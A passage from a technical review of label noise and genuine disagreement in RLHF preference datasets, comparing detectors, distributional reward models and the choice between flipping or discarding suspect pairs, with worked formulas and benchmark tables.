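A forced choice can also create disagreement between people who find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge whether responses were acceptable. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt, and on 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore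 formed Malaysia.

The 79 percent is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. Independent random judgments at that rate would produce more than one majority-accepted response on about 80 percent of prompts. The high acceptance rate still matters for pairwise data, because when both answers are acceptable, a detector may flag whichever one annotators choose less often.

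### Why contested pairs don't stand out

A near-zero margin between the reward scores of two responses may not reliably identify a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For one of their reward models, trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness scores, the average margin depended only partly on how well annotators agreed.

| Held-out HelpSteer2 pairs | Average predicted difference |
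|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Annotators mostly saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Annotators diverged | 1.22 |
| Annotators diverged, with significant preferences both ways | 1.34 |

The most sharply contested pairs scored closer to agreed pairs than to ties. Bradley–Terry models also gave contested and agreed pairs similar margins, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A model trained on every label still gives each response only one score. If detailed answers usually win, it scores them higher on new prompts, including those where many people would prefer a short answer.

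A minority label on a contested pair can have a margin as negative as that of a labeling mistake on a clear-cut pair. The ambiguous group in Collaborative Reward Modeling probably includes some contested pairs, but others may have a stable loss throughout training and so fall outside it.

Language model judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of diverging MultiPref pairs, 73.1 percent of pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 42.6 percent of pairs where they agreed on a tie. When one response in a diverging pair complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. If used as a detector, this judge would mostly flag the labels of annotators who preferred a refusal. In a separate test on unclear prompts, the judge gave responses that covered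 several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify.

### Predicting a range of rewards

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict how much people would disagree. Their mean-variance model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses' rewards is also normally distributed, and each label covers a range of differences. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label closer to its share of the annotators' votes.

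To identify contested pairs, they calculate

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B),

where λ is a constant chosen on separate data. A low value means that the expected difference is small compared with the range of opinion about the two responses. For HelpSteer2 they also trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

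They evaluated the models by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the influence-function tests. In this case, AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller margin as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
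| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores | – | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the ordinary ones. The mean-variance model also chose the preferred response as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model, scoring 66.4 percent on MultiPref against 66.3 percent. But an AUROC of 0.615 means that a contested pair still ranks below an agreed one 38 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for deciding which flagged pairs to keep, though it could help developers choose pairs for more annotation.

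The shape of the distribution may matter too. If half of readers love a response and half hate it, a normal distribution puts the most probability on a middling reward that few would give. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each step on a rating scale, so its distribution can have two peaks.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs training data with several labels per pair, which is scarce. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such public datasets, each with 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. By comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs.

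### Annotators who contradict themselves

When raters disagree, one or both may have no considered view. In surveys, people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they give different answers when asked again months later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behavior in two datasets of human ratings.

PRISM participants score language model responses on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person rated almost the same exchange twice, and in 20 percent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, response and model were identical in 44 of these conflicting cases, which the researchers classified by likely cause.

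| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A judgment about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

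The causes were inferred from the content and the scores, not from interviews. All 44 cases were chosen because their scores conflicted, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. But it is hard to attribute scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting to a difference in values.

PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 percent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

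A detector can't reliably separate randomly chosen labels from the rest, even though they seem like good candidates for removal. Suppose annotators are indifferent between two styles and choose at random, so that 100 labels split evenly and the correct margin is zero. A preliminary reward model may still score one style slightly higher, perhaps because its responses are longer. If a detector based on that model removes 80 percent of the labels for the other style, 50 labels remain against 10, and the margin rises to ln(50/10) = 1.61. Filtering has turned the model's slight bias into a strong preference, although the labels it kept were as random as the ones it removed.

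Preferences that people form on the spot can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers could defensibly train on. The correct margin is then ln(75/25) = 1.10, and removing the 25 percent of labels that favor B would inflate it, just as removing minority labels does when different people disagree.

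*Aligning to Illusions* tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of responses and explained each choice on a separate page. On 200 trials, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. One participant chose a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the factual accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. This is limited evidence that labels are random, because people may choose for good reasons and then trust the page about what they chose.

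The participants' choices also matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, close to the 58 percent agreement expected between two people drawn at random from a population split 70 to 30. So a typical pair in that study may have been about as uncertain as the example at the start of this section, with the same two explanations.

### Filtering annotators by consistency

Developers could instead remove the annotators who contradict themselves most. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the aggregate toward permissive judgments.

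The rating scale could explain some of this difference. An annotator who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A consistency filter would tend to keep such annotators and remove more permissive ones, including some who were paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

Careful recruitment is unlikely to solve the problem. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The inconsistencies also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

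Annotators can be consistent without answering the intended question. One may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass any test that repeats questions, and their disagreement would look like a lasting difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the instructions in such cases. Saravanan and colleagues similarly caution that their own repeat-label test can establish that a disagreement persists, but not that it reflects meaningful pluralism.

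### Asking annotators to check their own labels

The most direct test for a careless label is to ask the annotator again. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli also gave this task to the nine judges. It differs from comparing responses, but both tasks produce careless labels and reasonable disagreements.

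In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation. In one item, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to decide whether it could cost as much as $5. One annotator first labeled this a contradiction, then realized that the text gave no upper limit.

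By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels (14.7 percent) were errors. Removing them left an average of 1.5 valid labels per item, which means that much of the disagreement remained after careful review. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then had several detectors rank the labels from most to least suspicious.

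| Detector | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Low average probability during training | 23.7 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4, given the explanations | 46 |
| Judgments of the other annotators | 47 |

More than three quarters of the labels that the training-based detector flagged were valid. The detector uses the same signal as dataset cartography and is closely related to ranking by mean loss. GPT-4 did about as well as the other annotators, although it had explanations that the training-based detectors lacked. Most preference datasets don't include such explanations.

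Of GPT-4's top 100 flagged labels, 46 were errors and at most 11 were valid labels on items with only one plausible answer. The rest, at least 43, were valid labels on items where annotators still disagreed after review. Such labels made up roughly half of the dataset because Weber-Genzel and colleagues had deliberately sampled items with earlier disagreement. GPT-4 therefore flagged few valid labels on clear-cut items, but it flagged valid labels on contested items about as often as random selection would.

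Weber-Genzel and colleagues got their best results by ranking labels by how many annotators had chosen them and breaking ties with the training-based score. Average precision, which summarizes precision over the whole ranking, rose from 40.8 percent with vote counts alone to 50.4 percent. Using the other annotators' judgments gave 46.5 percent. Margins and losses may therefore be more useful for choosing among labels that few annotators support than for replacing extra annotators.

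Second reviews take a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the 500 items in the first round and 15 hours in the second. *EVADE* (2025) has language models generate and validate explanations instead. For preference pairs, it would be faster to have the same annotators relabel a small random sample. This would give developers an overall error rate for choosing a cutoff, but would not identify the wrong labels outside the sample.

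Reviewers should make these judgments without seeing the detector's output. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that people who check machine-generated labels tend to accept plausible suggestions rather than do the extra work of disagreeing. They also describe low-paid workers who give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid penalties. Agreement between annotators can therefore hide some contested pairs.

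### Using annotators' identities

If a dataset records who gave each label, a model can separate disagreements between groups of annotators from scattered mistakes. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a Bayesian model that assumes one correct answer per item for each group. Earlier models of annotator reliability assume a single correct answer per item and treat any other answer as a mistake.

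Let T_ik be the correct label on item i for group k. Annotator j, who belongs to that group, gives this label with probability θ_j and otherwise answers carelessly. The probability of observing label a is

P(a) = θ_j × [1 if a = T_ik, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a),

where ξ_j(a) is how often annotator j gives answer a when careless. NUTMEG estimates the groups' answers and each annotator's reliability together, by finding the values that best explain all the labels.

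As a simplified example, suppose annotators answer sincerely 80 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of two options at random. Each label then matches the view of the annotator's group with probability 0.9, so each vote multiplies the odds that the group prefers the chosen option by 9. If ten annotators from one group vote seven to three for A, the odds that the group prefers A are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. NUTMEG would treat the three votes for B as careless and lower its estimate of those annotators' reliability. If those three votes instead come from all three members of a second group, the odds that this group prefers B are 9³, or 729 to 1, and NUTMEG would keep both answers.

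Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 500 items, five labels per item, and 150 annotators, 20 percent of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, standard methods recovered fewer of the minority's true answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the most similar earlier model. The simulated annotators followed NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, so these results are probably a best case.

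NUTMEG needs enough labels from each group. With five randomly assigned annotators per item, about a third of the items would have no labels from a group that makes up 20 percent of the pool. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92 percent accuracy for a group with 30 percent of the annotators, but a group with 10 percent needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when it was very rare, so it could mistake some scattered errors for a group's opinion and keep them.

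Ivey and colleagues also trained classifiers on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels helped classifiers predict how each group's answers would be distributed. For offensiveness, the results did not differ significantly from those with other methods or the raw labels.

Demographic groups may not explain disagreements in preference data well, since people often differ over length and format. *Who and What?* (2026) found that variation in labels may depend more on individuals' reactions to particular items than on annotator characteristics. If someone prefers short answers and most of their demographic group doesn't, NUTMEG will treat that preference as carelessness. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by their labeling behavior instead, but they did not test this.

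### Filters that keep minority labels

Some developers remove or discount minority labels even when they may be sincere. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes minority labels as a mix of mistakes and subjective judgments, and reduces the influence of both so that the model better matches the general public's preferences. Liu and colleagues try to avoid conflicting labels because, in their early experiments, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. The notes their pipeline attaches to each pair help avoid such conflicts, and can also show why two similar pairs have opposite labels.

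*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse of ordinary cleaning. It uses a general reward model to find pairs whose labels conflict with the model's predictions, then keeps those pairs and discards the rest. The aim is to use PRISM data to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries on the preferences that set that country's annotators apart.

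Some of the conflicting labels are mistakes, so Oh and colleagues give less weight to larger disagreements. If m is the general model's margin on a pair, the weight is

W = min(e^(m/β), 1),

where β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair at m = −0.5 has a weight of 0.61 and one at m = −3 has a weight of 0.05. This reverses the usual effect of the Bradley–Terry loss. If the country's model starts as a copy of the general one, a pair's initial gradient weight is σ(−m) × e^m = σ(m), the probability that the general model gives to the recorded label. The least plausible labels therefore have the least influence, when they would normally have the most.

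The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of the two starting models. The right column covers only test pairs meant to represent each country's distinctive preferences.

| Training data for the country's model | All test pairs | Distinctive test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | – |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only conflicting pairs, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
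| Only conflicting pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

A model trained on all of a country's labels still got most of that country's distinctive preferences wrong. Training only on conflicting pairs reversed this but pushed overall accuracy below chance. Accuracy also fell below chance when Wang and colleagues trained on the pairs with the lowest margins. Weighting restored overall accuracy with only a third to a half of the data. However, filtering and weighting improved overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.3 points over training on all the data, and most of the improvement on distinctive pairs disappeared after tuning for overall accuracy.

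It is also unclear how many of the conflicting labels reflect culture. The general model contradicted about 41 percent of the countries' labels, far more than cultural differences alone seem likely to explain. Some of those labels are probably slips, others are personal tastes, and in some cases the general model is wrong. The weighting treats a label as less likely to be sincere the more strongly the general model contradicts it. But Zhang and colleagues found that reward models also give confident scores to contested pairs, so this rule will suppress some sincere minority preferences along with the mistakes.

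## Flipping or discarding suspect pairs

Once a detector flags pairs, developers can discard them or flip their labels. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them mislabeled, and a detector flags 2,000 pairs with 60 percent precision. It catches 1,200 mislabeled pairs, misses 800, and wrongly flags 800 correct ones. Discarding the flagged pairs leaves 800 errors among 8,000 pairs. Flipping them keeps all 10,000 pairs but leaves 1,600 errors, because the 800 correct labels that were flipped are now wrong too.

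| Detection precision | Wrong labels after discarding | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 1,600 of 10,000 (16%) |
| 83% | 340 of 8,000 (4.25%) | 680 of 10,000 (6.8%) |

Both precisions are realistic. People agreed with about 60 percent of the flips that Skywork's older reward models proposed, and GPT-4 rejected about 84 percent of the labels in the lowest-margin block of HH-RLHF.

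More generally, let e be the share of labels that are wrong, f the share of pairs flagged and q the precision. The error rates are then

after discarding: (e − fq) / (1 − f)

after flipping: e + f(1 − 2q)

Discarding flagged pairs lowers the error rate whenever the detector's precision, q, is above the original error rate, e, which only requires the detector to do better than random flagging. Flipping them lowers it only when q is above one half. In the example, with a detector that has 40 percent precision, discarding the flagged pairs would reduce the error rate from 20 to 15 percent, while flipping them would raise it to 24 percent.

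Flipping the flagged pairs is the same as discarding them and then adding them back with their labels reversed. Flipping therefore produces cleaner data than discarding only if the returned pairs have a lower error rate than the pairs the detector didn't flag. The returned pairs have an error rate of 1 − q, which is 40 percent in the first case and 17 percent in the second. Flipping cannot produce cleaner data than discarding in this example, but it can when a dataset has many more errors than the detector flags.

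### When the extra pairs are worth having

Discarding suspect pairs removes a fifth of the data in this example, and a rough rule helps weigh that loss against the cleaner labels. Random errors at rate ε multiply the average signal in each label by 1 − 2ε but leave the variance about the same, so for close comparisons, N such labels carry about as much information as N(1 − 2ε)² correct ones.

By this rule, the 10,000 uncleaned labels are worth 3,600 correct ones. At 60 percent precision, discarding the suspect pairs raises this to about 5,100, and flipping them raises it to about 4,600. At 83 percent, discarding gives about 6,700 and flipping about 7,500. The two methods work equally well at a precision of about 70 percent.

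The true break-even point is probably higher, because wrong labels do more harm than the rule implies on clear-cut comparisons and a detector's mistakes are not random. If the detector is biased toward long answers, many of the 800 correct labels it flags will favor the shorter answer. Discarding would remove those labels, but flipping would make them wrongly favor the longer answer.

The extra pairs kept by flipping matter most when data is scarce, either overall or for one kind of prompt. If most of a dataset's difficult coding questions are in flagged pairs, discarding those pairs leaves the reward model with few such questions to learn from. Losing a fifth of 160,000 similar conversations matters much less.

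Developers can also choose something in between. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight w between 0 and 1. If the model assigns probability p to the recorded label, the training loss uses

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

in place of p. At w = 1 the pair trains as usual, at w = 0 the label counts as flipped, and at w = 1/2 the pair has no effect, which amounts to discarding it. If errors are random within the flagged set, a natural weight is the share of its labels that are correct. That is 0.40 at 60 percent precision, which is close to discarding, and 0.17 at 83 percent, which is closer to flipping. Label smoothing, a third option, trains on a fixed mix of both possible labels, which limited the damage from low-margin pairs in tests by Wang and colleagues but did worse than plain DPO when Luo and colleagues applied it to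 every pair.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

The broadest comparison of flipping and discarding is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li presented at NeurIPS 2025. It applies 13 cleaning methods to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, whose training sets range from 8,677 to 160,800 pairs. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. They measured the average gold reward of its outputs on test prompts, and had GPT-4o compare 200 of these outputs with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

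Five of the detectors have both a discarding and a flipping version. Each cell in the table below gives the gold reward for discarding, then for flipping.

| Detector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward margin | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
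| Committee, unanimous | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Committee, majority | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Perplexity gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Discarding the pairs flagged by a majority of the six reward models gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs did worse on every dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it cut the reward to about half of what the uncleaned data gave. Discarding did better than flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons in the table.

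Flipping beat discarding in the other four comparisons, which used the unanimous committee on HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, and reward margins and the perplexity gap on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, flipping after a unanimous vote also beat every discarding method except the majority vote. The margin result on UltraFeedback is less impressive because flipping only matched the uncleaned data.

The perplexity gap provides little evidence about flipping in general. It compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, so it measures difficulty more than quality, and there is little reason to expect the labels it flags to be wrong.

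Flipping also has a disadvantage in this benchmark that it wouldn't have in reward model training. Llama3-8B first learns to imitate the chosen responses, so a mistaken flip gives it a worse answer to copy as well as reversing a comparison. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where language models wrote the prompts to be harmful, that answer might be harmful.

But flipping can't fully account for the low scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, because discarding after a unanimous vote scored 3.27 there, almost as low as flipping. The pairs that all six models reject are only some of those that a majority rejects. Removing these most certain errors halved the reward, while removing every pair that a majority rejected raised it by a third, which is hard to explain. The policies may have switched between mostly refusing harmful requests and mostly complying with them, in which case small changes in the data could have large effects.

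### Pairs that no flip can repair

To find out why discarding did better, Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting, a vague question, or a request for a list of product descriptions with no information about the products, and their responses were usually generic or made up. Some flagged pairs had correct labels.

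If both responses in a pair invent product details, neither label is useful. The error rates at the start of this section don't cover such pairs, because they are based on every label being either right or wrong. Suppose that of 2,000 flagged pairs, 800 are labeled wrongly, 500 are labeled correctly and 700 have no better response. Flipping all the labels corrects 800, makes 500 correct ones wrong and leaves 700 that still teach an arbitrary preference. Discarding removes all 2,000 pairs, including the 500 that were labeled correctly.

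Yeh and Li don't say how many of the 50 flagged pairs had each problem, but other results in the benchmark also suggest that prompts mattered. Two of the 13 methods ignore the labels. They use a model to tag each prompt by topic and intent, then keep 6,000 prompts with either the most tags or the most varied tags.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
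| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with the most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

On HH-RLHF, both methods outperform discarding pairs based on their reward margin, while keeping less than 4 percent of the data. Some of the benefit of discarding pairs may therefore be unrelated to wrong labels.

Training less may also have helped, by keeping the model closer to its starting point. Each model made one pass through its data, so a model trained on 6,000 pairs received less than a twentieth as many updates as one trained on all of HH-RLHF. Flipping doesn't change the amount of training, so the benchmark doesn't fully separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of less training.

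### Choosing a cutoff

A committee vote has a built-in threshold, but a method based on margins needs a cutoff. Raising the cutoff lowers precision, because the newly flagged pairs have higher margins and are less likely to be mislabeled. The choice of cutoff should therefore depend on the error rate among the newly flagged pairs rather than the average over all flagged pairs. Discarding the new pairs makes the data cleaner if their error rate is higher than that of the pairs that would remain. Flipping their labels makes the data cleaner only if more than half of those labels are wrong.

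Flipping should therefore require stronger evidence of a wrong label than discarding. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the HH-RLHF labels with the lowest mean margins but fewer than half of those with mean margins near zero. A developer could flip the labels with the lowest margins and discard some of the pairs between these two groups, much as RIME uses separate loss thresholds for flipping and ignoring labels.

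If the margins were accurate and the flips random, developers could calculate where flipping should stop. For a label with a negative margin m, the odds that someone flipped it are

e^|m| × ε / (1 − ε),

where ε is the share of flipped labels in the dataset. With ε at 20 percent, half of the labels at a margin of −1.4 are flipped, and 83 percent of those at −3.0. The remaining labels at each margin are honest choices of the less popular response. Luo and colleagues prove a related limit for a dataset in which half the labels are flipped. Even a detector that knows a pair's true margin d misjudges its single label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), or 12 percent of the time at a margin of 2.

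Yeh and Li tested cutoffs from 10 to 40 percent, discarding the pairs with the lowest margins. The table shows the resulting gold rewards.

| Share discarded | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

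They conclude that the best share to discard is between 20 and 30 percent, in line with the estimated noise in HH-RLHF. The rewards only weakly support this conclusion. The best cutoff falls in that range for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for HelpSteer2 it is 40 percent, though the difference in reward is negligible. On UltraFeedback, no cutoff beat the uncleaned data, and the reward fell further with each increase in the cutoff. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, whose errors may be consistent enough for the margin models to learn them.

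The perplexity gap supports the claim even less, since its best cutoff was 10 percent on three of the four datasets. Across both methods, a cutoff of 20 or 30 percent gave the highest reward in three of eight cases. About four would be expected by chance, since those are two of the four cutoffs tested.

The results also vary too much to locate an optimum. Discarding 10 percent of HelpSteer2 lowered the reward by 0.85, but discarding another 10 percent restored it. If that swing comes from chance differences between training runs, a gap of a few tenths of a point could also be chance. A developer would do better to have people relabel a small sample of pairs at several margins and use the error rates to set the cutoff.

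### How much weight the benchmark can bear

Given swings of that size, the majority vote's advantage over uncleaned data is convincing on HH-RLHF (1.3 points) and PKU-SafeRLHF (2.2 points), but not on UltraFeedback (0.14) or HelpSteer2 (0.33). In other experiments by Yeh and Li, discarding by majority vote raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset. With four other base models, it helped every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight cases on the other two datasets. Yeh and Li didn't repeat these tests with flipping.

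Yeh and Li chose the cutoffs for the margin and perplexity methods by how well the resulting policies performed, which favors those methods over the committee. The cutoff also affects how discarding compares with flipping. For the perplexity gap on UltraFeedback, the main results use a 40 percent cutoff, where discarding scored 3.99 and flipping scored 4.07. Discarding scored 4.17 at the 10 percent cutoff, so one of flipping's four wins depends on the reported cutoff.

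GPT-4o's comparisons are less informative than the gold rewards because Yeh and Li count ties as successes. If two equally good models tied on 30 percent of prompts, each would have a "win-tie rate" of 65 percent. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had rates of at least 58 percent, but only three had a higher gold reward than using the uncleaned data. With 200 prompts, the rates also have a sampling error of about three percentage points.

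The committee includes a Skywork model, and the main gold reward model derives from the same series. One of the two alternative evaluators, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, belongs to the same family as another committee member, QRM-Gemma-2-27B. The other, OffsetBias, has no obvious connection to the committee.

Biases shared by the committee and QRM, the related evaluator, may have inflated some scores, but they probably don't explain the overall ranking. If they did, the committee should rank higher under QRM than under OffsetBias. Instead, discarding by majority vote ranked first on all four datasets under OffsetBias and on only two under QRM. QRM's highest score went to the uncleaned data on UltraFeedback and to a different method on PKU-SafeRLHF.

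A more basic limitation is that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so the results show which datasets produced better policies but don't measure the detectors' accuracy.

### Studies in which flipping helped

Wang and colleagues flipped the HH-RLHF labels with the lowest mean margins across their ten reward models. Reward models trained only on those pairs had done worse than chance, but flipping the labels made the pairs useful for training. Wang and colleagues then flipped suspect labels within the full dataset and tested the resulting reward model on three versions of the validation set: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed.

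The outcome depended on the test labels. On the original labels, the model trained on uncleaned data reached a higher accuracy before it declined. On the other two versions, its accuracy fluctuated, while the model trained on flipped labels was steadier and did better overall. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model trained on uncleaned data was fitting noise. That is plausible, since if annotators made the same kinds of mistake in the training and test sets, a model that learned those mistakes would score higher on the original labels. But so would a model that had learned the annotators' real preferences, so the result partly depends on whether GPT-4's judgments or the annotators' are treated as correct.

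For RLTHF, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human labels and flipped every label with a negative margin. This flipped 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR, OpenAI's summarization dataset. They then trained policies with DPO on the original and flipped data, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the outputs with those of the starting model on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

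| DPO training data | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is well beyond sampling error, but the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR is not. Xu and colleagues took the results as evidence that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. They didn't test discarding the same pairs, so the experiment only shows that flipping can be better than leaving the labels unchanged.

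The flipped labels then served as the true human labels in all the other experiments. This probably explains why RLTHF reached nearly 90 percent accuracy on a dataset as noisy as HH-RLHF. The flipped labels were the ones a reward model predicted least well, so the test partly measured agreement with that model.

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for flipping because they compared it with discarding. Using an early version of the Skywork pipeline, they trained reward models after each of eight rounds of curation, both on the kept pairs alone and on the kept pairs plus the flipped suspect pairs. The scores below are averages across reward model benchmarks after the last round.

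| Curation method | Rejected pairs discarded | Rejected pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Language models and a reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, adding the flipped pairs raised the score at every stage, by 2 to 5.2 points. Without it, adding them lowered the score at seven of nine stages, including the starting point. At full scale, the final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 when trained on 26 million kept pairs, while an experimental version that also used flipped pairs from the other 14 million averaged 88.6.

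More data alone is unlikely to explain these gains, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the same experiments produced almost no improvement. The flipped pairs apparently helped because their reversed labels were mostly correct.

### Why the results differ

Detection precision explains much of the conflict. In human checks by Liu and colleagues, people disagreed with 14 percent of the labels that Skywork's full filter kept, but with only 8 percent of those it flipped. Flipping those pairs instead of discarding them therefore made the dataset both larger and more accurate. With the older Gemma model as the filter, people disagreed with 28 percent of the kept labels and 39 percent of the flipped ones, so adding the flipped pairs would have made the dataset less accurate.

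That Gemma model is closely related to, and may be a version of, one of the six models on the PrefCleanBench committee. If the committee's precision was also near 60 percent, discarding would be expected to do better than flipping, and under the majority rule it did on all four datasets. The unanimous rule flags fewer pairs and is probably more precise, and flipping then did about as well as discarding. It was clearly better on HH-RLHF, 0.16 ahead on HelpSteer2, and less than 0.1 behind on the other two datasets.

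Whether flipping helps also depends on the cause of the errors. The human-labeled examples that guided Skywork's pipeline mostly had a clear answer. The PrefCleanBench committee had no such guidance and flagged many pairs with vague prompts or two poor responses. A detector could correctly identify those pairs as bad training data even though flipping their labels would not help.

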